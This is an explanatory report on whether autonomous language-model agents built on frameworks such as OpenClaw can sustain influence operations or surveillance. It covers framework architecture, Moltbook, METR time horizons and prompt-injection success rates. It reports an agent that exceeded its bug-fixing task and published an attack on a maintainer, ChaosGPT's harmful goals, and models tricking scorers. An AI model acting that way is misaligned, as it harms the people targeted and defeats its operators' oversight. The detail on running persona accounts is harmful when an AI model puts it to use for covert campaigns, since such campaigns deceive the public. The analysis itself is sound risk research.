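# Can autonomous language-model agents sustain influence campaigns and other long-running misuse?

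## Agents, agent frameworks and influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what an audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. For years people ran such operations on social media with paid staff and simple posting scripts. More recently, developers have connected language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search engines, software interfaces and social media accounts, so that a model can take actions as well as write. This raises the question of whether such a system could keep an influence operation going for weeks with little human help, or do other slow, harmful work, above all surveillance, where someone watches a group of people and builds profiles of them.

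*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of AI capabilities and risks, lists documented cases of AI-driven influence but reports little systematic evidence that such influence was widespread or more effective than influence by humans. How much of the work AI did on its own in those cases is a separate question, and the answer depends on a few distinctions.

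### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the model predicts that writing well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline some requests.

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal. A chatbot replies to a message and then does nothing until the person types again. If asked what the residents of a town are complaining about, a chatbot without tools writes a plausible paragraph based on its training. An agent runs a search, opens some of the pages it finds, saves notes and then searches for a complaint that keeps recurring.

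The model does not do the searching or the saving. That is the job of the agent framework, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, scheduling and accounts; engineers also call it a harness or a scaffold. AutoGPT and the newer OpenClaw are open-source examples. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis, divides the working life of such an agent into five stages:

1. At start-up the framework loads the standing instructions, plugins and security settings.
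2. It takes in new material, which may come from the user or from an untrusted web page.
3. The model reasons over that material together with whatever it retrieves from memory.
4. The model selects a tool and fills in the details of the call.
5. The framework carries out the action on some outside system.

According to the same analysis, this arrangement differs from earlier language-model applications in having persistent memory and links to other systems. Long-running work depends heavily on memory because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the framework has to store anything an agent learns on Monday and needs on Friday. An agent can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) examines the functional errors and usability gaps in frameworks that determine whether developers can build and run agents reliably.

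The older social media bot is an account controlled by a computer program. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes the usual malicious version, in which a "botmaster" monitors the accounts, and notes that before language models these bots mostly lacked interactivity and variety in their replies. For example, a program might post one of forty slogans every twenty minutes and follow anyone who uses a certain hashtag. This is automation, meaning software that repeats steps a person fixed in advance. An agent is autonomous to the degree that it, rather than a person, chooses the steps, reads the results and changes the plan.

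Adding a language model to a bot does not by itself make it autonomous. A bot that uses a model to write a new slogan every twenty minutes will post better slogans but otherwise work as it did before. Its posts may look identical to those of a true agent, so fluent text is poor evidence that an account is run autonomously.

### Open-source frameworks and open-weight models

Public debate tends to merge two kinds of openness. A framework is ordinary code, and it is open source if anyone may read, run and alter it. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters, so that users can download them and run the model on their own hardware. (Bengio and colleagues reserve "open source" for models whose essential components, such as training data and code, are free to use and modify as well. They class Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight.)

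An operator can choose the framework and the model separately. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which agents run influence campaigns against a made-up population. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 for their main runs, but they treat the model as a setting that a researcher can change without altering the rest of the architecture.

| Framework | Model | Who can see or stop the work |
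|---|---|---|
| Open source | Closed | The operator can rewrite the framework, but every request to the model still goes to its provider, which can refuse it, log it or close the account. |
| Open source | Open-weight | The whole system can run on the operator's own machines, out of any model provider's sight. |
| Closed | Closed | In a commercial product such as ChatGPT, one company controls both parts and can watch the tools as well as the text. |
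| Closed | Open-weight | The model's developer sees nothing. A vendor that hosts the framework might; if the operator wrote the framework privately, nobody does. |

A news story that blames "an open-source agent" doesn't establish whether a model provider could have noticed the misuse. If the model is closed, the provider's safeguards still apply, even if the agent framework is open source. Safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can train away refusals or delete filtering code, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. They put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an operator who uses open weights gives up some capability, though the gap is shrinking. If the operator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company may also be able to notice the misuse.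 Whether the framework and the model are open or closed, the operation still depends on a social media platform to host its accounts.

### What an influence operation consists of

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive attempt to sway the opinions of a target audience. The message can be true or false, and anyone can send it. Posting accurate statistics through invented local residents counts under this definition, but a minister lying under his own name does not. Besides persuading people, operators may want to stir up those who already agree, or to crowd an awkward story out of view, in which case the quality of any single post hardly matters. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.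 Each false identity is called a persona and has a name, a biography, a style and a history of posts.

An influence operation has seven stages: operators study the audience, create accounts and personas, write, post, amplify the posts, measure the response and adapt. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) analyze a real example, the PeaceData website, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020. The agency's staff registered domains and email addresses, invented editors with computer-generated faces, and used the same personas on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. They advertised for freelance writers on job sites, paid them through PayPal and gave some of the articles a political slant. They posted links in sympathetic Facebook groups and asked the freelancers, who didn't know whom they were working for, to share the articles with their own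 contacts. After the operation was exposed, they denied the allegations in public and in messages to the freelancers.

Analysts divide the sequence differently. Nimmo and Hutchins count ten links and place acquiring accounts before researching the audience, because someone who wants to look around a social network usually needs an account first. They also treat testing a platform's defences, evading detection and surviving removal as separate links. The ten phases in Olejnik and colleagues' simulator start with reconnaissance and include "laundering", the relaying of campaign material through further accounts. Few real operations go through every step. Nimmo and Hutchins drew up their list for investigators, since breaking any one link disrupts at least part of an operation, but it also describes the tasks an operator may need to carry out. Writing excellent posts is only one of the seven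 steps in the original sequence, and the last two, measuring and adapting, are the ones that require autonomy in the sense above.

Nimmo and Hutchins call an operation new only when its operators have changed most of their methods for acquiring and disguising accounts. By that standard, operators can sustain a campaign even after losing every account. Single accounts may last only days in an operation that lasts years. When Twitter removed a persona belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, the operators took over existing accounts, gave them the old name and picture, and announced the new account openly.

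### Why human labour was the limit

The best-documented troll farm (an organisation that pays people to post under false identities) is the same Internet Research Agency in its earlier years. When the US Department of Justice announced an indictment in 2018, it alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people, with separate departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance, and that more than 80 of them were working on the project aimed at the United States in July 2016. Gizmodo, reporting on the charges, said they allegedly worked in shifts to be online during American hours and took American holidays off. The Week's *The Russian digital agency Mueller indicted ran like 'a propaganda startup'*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives a monthly budget of about $1.25 million and mentions performance targets and internal audits.

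For that money, the agency got work that scripts could not do. Its staff posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and wrote directly to members of both communities. In 2016 they organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came. Scripted bots could repeat a slogan and inflate a count of likes around the clock for almost nothing, but they were brittle and failed in conversation. Operators therefore had to choose between scale and plausibility, and plausibility required staff paid by the hour.

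Goldstein and colleagues name three things that held such campaigns back: resources, content quality and ease of detection. All three depend on human labour. The number of writers limits the number of posts. Writers who don't know the target culture produce weak arguments and leave traces, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical mistake, or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. A convincing persona takes a long time to build and a platform can delete it in a moment, so some operators settle for low-effort distraction instead. Fluent text produced continuously and at low cost would ease each of these limits.

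Labour was not necessarily the main limit. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of coordinated agents with lasting identities. They use the Russian agency's 2016 Twitter campaign to show that human operation is expensive and slow, and leaves less room for trial and error. One percent of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would miss. Still, such concentrated exposure suggests that distribution was at least as much of a problem as staffing. If the posts kept reaching the same small group, more posts might only have reached that group more often. Agents help with distribution only if they can find and keep new audiences, which is a much stronger claim than that they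 write well.

### Misuse, and the argument in five premises

This section concerns misuse, in which a person wants a harmful result and directs the system towards it. AI researchers use the term misalignment for cases where an agent acts against its operator's wishes. The two can look alike from outside, since a stream of deceptive posts might come from an agent following instructions or from one that had drifted away from a harmless assignment. In misuse, the agent is supposed to serve the operator's aims, so straying off message or inventing a new goal limits what the operation can do. A model that refuses a request it judges harmful also disobeys the operator, though the developer trained it to refuse such requests.

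The case for worry can now be set out as an argument.

1. Agent frameworks supply the tools that an influence operation needs, including search, memory, scheduling and control of accounts.
2. A model inside such a framework can keep up the work for weeks with little human help.
3. The operator can avoid refusals, by choosing a model that does not refuse or by getting around the safeguards of one that does.
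4. Model providers and platforms do not stop the operation before it has done its work.
5. The output reaches people outside the operation and changes something they believe or do.

If all five hold, a single operator with an agent can run an effective influence campaign for weeks. Goldstein and colleagues used four premises in 2023: somebody builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the content gets out, and it affects its target. They had little reason to include a premise about endurance, because the models they described produced at most about 1,500 words at a stretch and struggled to stay coherent over long passages. Research has since moved towards longer campaigns. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a line of work that treats manipulation as a campaign of many linked decisions, in which bots learn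 when to post and when to stay inactive.

Any of the five premises can fail while the others hold. Spamouflage continued through repeated removals, but its posts typically drew no response from anyone outside the network. An agent might write persuasively but lose track of its personas by the third day. A capable closed model might do everything asked of it until the provider closes the account. Even if each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold together only about a third of the time.

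The premises are not independent, though, because meeting one can make another easier or harder to meet. An operator who picks an open-weight model to satisfy the third premise also avoids the provider's half of the fourth, but may give up some of the staying power that the second requires. The argument needs one system that meets every premise at once. Evidence that one model can work for days, that another complies with harmful requests and that a third persuades volunteers in a laboratory does not show that such a system exists.

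An influence operation may be harmful even if its agents cannot run for weeks alone. A person can step in every morning to repair the plan, and a staff of three may then do what once took eighty. The operator gets uplift, meaning more speed, scale or depth than the same people would manage without AI.

Surveillance, unlike an influence campaign, does not depend on persuading anyone, because the harm begins once a profile exists and someone can act on it. There may also be no posts for the public to notice. Nimmo and Hutchins observe that much information-gathering happens out of public view, where platforms, the managers of data systems and law enforcement are best placed to see it.

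## How an agent framework lets a model run accounts

The first premise was that agent frameworks supply the tools an influence operation needs. As a harmless example of what those tools do, suppose a small fishing museum lets an agent run its social media account for a week. The agent has to announce an exhibition of model boats, answer visitors' questions and tell the curator on Sunday how it went.

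### The action loop and its tools

At each step, the framework sends the model one long text containing the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. The model answers with an ordinary message or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a search query. The framework runs the tool, adds the results to the record and sends everything back to the model. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as thought, action and observation. The cycle repeats until the model answers without calling a tool or the framework reaches a limit the operator set.

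On Monday the agent opens the museum's website, finds the exhibition dates, drafts a post and calls the posting tool. The platform rejects the post as too long. The error message goes into the record like any other result, and the model writes a shorter version. A script would have stopped there unless its programmer had planned for that error.

A search tool returns text, while a browser tool lets the agent click buttons and fill in forms. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoRedClaw* that OpenClaw-type agents commonly use services such as Gmail through the ordinary web page or a command-line program, without a purpose-built connector. So an agent can often use a site whose owners never planned for agents.

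Posting also requires a login. The framework stores the account's password or access token, so the agent can answer a visitor while the curator is asleep. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* that such frameworks use one shared set of credentials for outgoing calls, whatever prompted the call. If the museum's agent also has credentials for the curator's email, a stranger's comment could in principle cause it to send a message from that address.

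OpenClaw links these pieces through the gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. It stays connected to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services and passes each incoming message to the right session. The curator can correct the opening time by text message without looking at the software.

### What persists between sessions

Each session starts with a fresh record, and the model's weights do not change during the week, so the model retains nothing on Tuesday from what it read on Monday. The framework provides continuity by loading text files from the operator's computer at the start of each session.

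| File | What it holds | The museum's version |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Working instructions | Check the website before quoting a price |
| SOUL.md | Persona and limits on behaviour | A friendly volunteer's tone, no politics |
| USER.md | Facts about the agent's user | The curator's name and days off |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term notes | The side entrance has a ramp |
| HEARTBEAT.md | What to do on each scheduled waking | Read new comments, then check tomorrow's events |

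On Tuesday a visitor asks about wheelchair access. The agent messages the curator, learns about the ramp and writes it down. When someone else asks on Friday, the agent answers from its notes. An agent without memory would have to ask the curator again, or might invent an answer. It could still avoid announcing the exhibition twice by rereading the museum's public posts. But it would lose anything that was never posted, such as a promise to hold twenty tickets for a teacher, or the reason for saving the best photograph until Saturday.

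*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an experiment with agents on a live network, included one condition in which agents had no memory of earlier sessions. Their instructions read, in part, "Each session is completely fresh; you have no history."

Memory also preserves mistakes. If the agent wrongly notes on Tuesday that the museum closes on Wednesdays, it may repeat the error all week, because the framework reloads the note every session, just as it would a correct one.

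Instructions for recurring jobs go into skills, which are folders whose main file is SKILL.md. The museum might have a skill for cropping and captioning photographs. The agent reads the full instructions only when a task calls for them, which saves room in the record. Plugins are more intrusive extensions because their code runs inside the framework with all of its privileges.

The agent described so far acts only when somebody writes to it. A scheduler can also start a session at set times. OpenClaw users call this the heartbeat. The museum's agent might run every four hours, finding nothing to do at noon, then three questions and a complaint at four o'clock. Separate timed tasks can handle fixed events, such as Sunday's summary.

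Several agents can also share the work, with one searching the archive for photographs, another answering comments, and a third checking drafts against the website. Each has its own record, so a long archive search doesn't crowd out the conversation with visitors. But an agent has access to the others' work only if they pass it on or write it into a shared file.

### What a deceptive campaign could reuse

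Nearly all of this would work unchanged in a deceptive campaign. The loop, the browser, the memory files and the scheduler work the same way for a museum's account as for the account of an invented resident with opinions about a local election. The persona is a paragraph in a text file, and the framework processes a false biography the same way as an instruction to sound like a friendly volunteer. The operator can also set the degree of autonomy in writing. One rule file in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* gives agents full freedom to post and start conversations, with the line "Do not wait for human input."

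The main gap is accounts, because a campaign needs many, while the museum already has the one it needs under its own name. The framework stores logins but can't make a platform accept new users. Agents can open accounts on sites that welcome them. In February 2026, a computer science student, Jack Luo, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening matches without his explicit direction. Opening accounts is much harder on a large social network that looks for fake ones. The museum's agent can also count visitors on Saturday, but an agent running a campaign has no equally simple way to measure whether anyone changed their mind.

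The framework's weaknesses would also affect an operator. If an account reads its replies, strangers can put instructions in front of the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Niu and colleagues ran 406 adversarial tasks, including hidden instructions and tampered memory, on three frameworks with five models. The attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the framework and model. Li and colleagues tested seven frameworks with four models and found success rates above 50% for most systems. Both groups planted their attacks in material such as files, web pages and skills, so the rates may not apply to replies on a social network. Still, a covert operation has more to lose than a legitimate account holder, such as a museum, if a hostile reader gets its agent to disclose its instructions.

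### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Much of this design predates the recent attention to it. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT split the goals into smaller tasks and worked through them by calling GPT-4 in a loop, with web browsing and file storage as tools.

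Within weeks of Auto-GPT's release, someone set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity and, among other goals, control people through manipulation. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted insulting tweets about humankind. It is an early case of an agent with a harmful goal and a social media account, though it accomplished little beyond posting a few tweets.

AutoGPT agents tended to stall. They lost track of finished tasks and repeated them, sometimes endlessly. They also worked from their own earlier output, so an invented fact in one step could spoil every later step. Long runs were expensive because each step required another paid call to the model. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per thousand tokens of input (about 750 words). A step with 6,000 tokens of accumulated record therefore cost at least 18 cents before the model wrote anything, and a hundred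 such steps cost at least $18.

When the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025, models could already read far more text at once and finish much longer tasks than earlier models could. Setting up an agent had also become easier. According to UNU's *the lobster in the machine*, frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph required users to write code, while OpenClaw users could type a WhatsApp message. The article credits OpenClaw mainly with making agents usable outside the developer's terminal.

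The project began as Warelay and had become Clawdbot by early January 2026. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and three days later, on 30 January, he renamed it OpenClaw. By early March, about 247,000 people had starred it on GitHub. By then Steinberger had also announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the software.

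OpenClaw has since become less of a hobby project. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, changed installation, memory, skills, automations and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). It still left the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, off by default. In September, the software company Red Hat announced its sponsorship of the foundation in Watt's *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (2026). The October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups and a way to find installed skills. By late November, the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, was seeking business customers, judging by the interview listed in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). Security has lagged behind. Niu and colleagues cite more than 1,184 malicious skills on OpenClaw's official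 marketplace and over 130 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026.

### Moltbook

The largest public record of ordinary OpenClaw installations comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzes more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. In the first days, agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos about the end of humanity. Screenshots spread quickly, and many people took them as evidence that machines were organizing themselves.

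Then the security company Wiz looked at Moltbook's database, which had been left open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple loop. Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and until 1 February a stranger could rewrite other users' posts. A screenshot of a post from that week is therefore weak evidence about who wrote it.

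Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting on their own from agents prompted by people. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at irregular times makes the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li considered accounts that scored under 0.5 autonomous and took scores over 1 as signs of human influence.

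Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range and 54.8% in the human-influenced range, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

These figures are less reliable than they look. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of its wakings would score about 0.7 and miss the autonomous range, even though nobody prompted it. If a single two-day outage counts as a gap, it would raise the two-week score of an account that otherwise posts exactly every four hours to slightly above 1. A plain script with no language model would also score as clearly autonomous. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, which looks much more like scripted bot farming than conversation.

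Moltbook's shutdown after the security breach also served as an accidental experiment. The site was offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, far above their usual share. Li takes this as support for the method. It at least shows that their owners were paying attention, though attentive owners don't necessarily write the posts. About three-quarters of the agents Li had first classed as autonomous did not appear in the later data. This is a bad sign for operations meant to run unattended, because a routine reset can require a person to reconnect every account.

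*Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis, concludes that public traces alone cannot settle how much of the activity was prompted by humans and how much was autonomous. That seems right for any particular post. The human influence is clearer overall, because people write the files that set each agent's persona and posting rules, even when nobody prompts individual posts. For this reason, *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the typical Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona". It also documents people using the platform for high-volume spam and for posts with hidden instructions aimed at other agents.

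Agents on Moltbook behaved in ways that would weaken an influence campaign. They rarely returned a comment, with reciprocity 23 times lower than in human social networks by Li's measure. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. Upvotes made them post more and pulled their later posts further from the persona. An operator who wanted an agent to pose as a retired nurse for six weeks would have to correct this drift. Few Moltbook owners had reason to correct it, though, so the drift there is weak evidence of what a careful operator could achieve.

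Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*).

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent's account, crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because the project had set that issue aside for human beginners. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

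The post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worked out from the account's public activity that the post appeared 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch when the agent acted at regular intervals day and night. No single person could keep that up, so software was almost certainly running the account. The timing doesn't show whether someone had told the agent to retaliate.

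The operator later came forward anonymously. In an account preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator describes a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent created and managed its own timed reminders to check mentions, submit code and answer comments. It also kept a blog so that the operator could follow its work without constant messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

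The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions and not to stand down. The file contained no instruction to harass anyone and no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Some lines, with their spelling mistakes, look human-written, while others may be the agent's own edits, since OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to update it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are his personal estimates. The operator is anonymous, the only activity logs are GitHub's, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours.

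If Shambaugh's main guess is correct, the agent researched a stranger, wrote an attack and published it on accounts it already controlled, all in an afternoon and with hardly any supervision. Those are most of the steps an influence operation needs. In an earlier post in the same series, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This was an informal tally made after the affair had become news, so it doesn't show how far the attack would have spread if Shambaugh had ignored it.

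The incident also shows why someone running a covert campaign would not want an agent to take initiative beyond its task. The agent was assigned to fix bugs but ended up in a feud that brought thousands of curious strangers to its accounts.

### A new capability or convenient packaging?

An agent framework arguably contains nothing new. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account of running OpenClaw on a small computer, describes it as just a set of prompts, a connector to other services and a timer. Niu and colleagues compare its memory to a computer's file system, its skills to installed applications and its skill marketplace to a package repository. A competent programmer could connect a model to one social media account, save its notes in a file and run it every four hours without inventing anything.

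In 2015, that programmer could not have scripted the step in the loop where the software reads an unexpected comment and picks a sensible response. The model supplies that step. AutoGPT already had the loop, the browser and the files in 2023, yet it kept repeating steps without making progress, which suggests that better models account for much of the improvement since then. The frameworks also improved, so a clean test would run a 2026 model inside the 2023 software.

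Comparisons within a single platform suggest that some outcomes depend on the model and others on the software around it. On OpenClaw, adversarial tasks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5.4 and about 22% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, but malicious plugins succeeded every time on unhardened frameworks, whichever model was running. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a similar split on Moltbook, where posting volume and spam changed overnight when the platform's hard rules changed. The sycophantic tone and uniform vocabulary did not change, and the paper attributes these to the models. If so, an operator can set the number of posts with a line of instructions but would find it harder to make forty personas sound like different people.

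How much capability a framework adds depends on who is using it. It adds a great deal to a bare model, which can't log in to accounts, start a task at a scheduled time or look up what it said earlier. A state agency with its own programmers could build the same thing, so it gains mostly time. People who can't program gain the most, because they can now download for free what the Internet Research Agency needed an IT department to maintain.

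The first premise holds in that limited sense, though the supply of accounts is its weak point. It does not imply the second premise. The matplotlib agent's files and reminders could have kept starting new sessions for a month, but a scheduler does this whether the agent is competent or confused.

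## What long-horizon means and how it is measured

The second premise is that a model inside an agent framework can keep up the work for weeks with little human help. Developers call their newest agents "long-horizon", but that doesn't necessarily mean the agents can do this. People use the term for four kinds of length, and a task can have one of them without the others.

| Kind of length | A task that is long mainly in this way | Does a campaign need it? |
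|---|---|---|
| Many steps | Renaming 5,000 photographs one at a time | Yes, though most steps are short and repetitive |
| Many hours of human-equivalent work | Finding out why a large program gives a wrong total | Only for planning and for repairing the plan |
| Long calendar time | Ordering a book and sending thanks when it arrives a month later | Yes |
| No end point | Making a wedding speech funnier until the car arrives | Yes |

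An influence campaign takes a lot of calendar time because audiences and personas take weeks to build. It also has no natural end point, since an aim such as lowering trust in a town's mayor is never complete. A campaign therefore involves many steps, but most are small, such as reading a thread and writing a reply, which a person can do in ten minutes. Designing the campaign or figuring out why it is failing requires connected work that would take a person many hours.

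Most tests measure only one or two of these. LPS-Bench, a safety test for agents that operate computers, uses tasks with many steps. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure, is based on hours of human-equivalent work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the five-step procedure for measuring it.

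1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.
2. Paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
3. The model, inside an agent framework, makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.
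4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis, write METR's original curve as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

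The measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems. Those two points imply a β of about 0.95. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of roughly two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

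METR states that a time horizon is also not how long an agent can run, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's definition of a task matters even more for campaigns. Under it, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Likewise, a thousand unrelated posts over six weeks are a ten-minute task repeated a thousand times. They become a longer task only if the posts depend on each other, for example when a persona has to stay consistent with what it said in week one, or when the operator changes the message because the first version didn't work.

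### The newest figures

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes and found faster recent growth, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023.

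Newer models then began to exceed the range that the test could measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR published a harder suite of tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

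The older suite already had this weakness. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all 228 tasks without usable human times. Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizon. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes between the two 2025–26 versions of the suite, although the model was the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake, since corrected, that had inflated recent horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20%.

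The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So "about a working week" could plausibly mean two days or more than two weeks. Judging whether an agent can do a particular job today requires the horizon, which is the less certain figure.

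Nguyen and Fithian also found that, among tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. These were software tasks, so the pattern may well not hold for social media. If it does, a model that can write a two-minute reply can probably also do most of the half-hour jobs in a campaign, such as reading up on a local dispute before joining in.

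### Why small errors add up, and why retries help

Suppose a job has 200 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the whole job. If failures are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Now suppose the agent notices every failure and retries that step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times, and the chance of finishing the job rises to about 98%.

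Nearly all of that improvement comes from noticing. An agent that notices only half of its failures finishes about 36% of the time.

The second attempt also needs a fair chance of working. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying does not help on the tasks it always fails. Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which this happened in models that did not reason before answering. Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. The paper also notes that a model asked to reconsider can change a right answer to a wrong one.

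*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task, much as radioactive atoms decay. An agent with 99% reliability per step would have a half-life of 69 steps, meaning about a 50% chance of completing that many without failing. The idea fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. With a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon of 55 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, close to METR's figure of 20 minutes.

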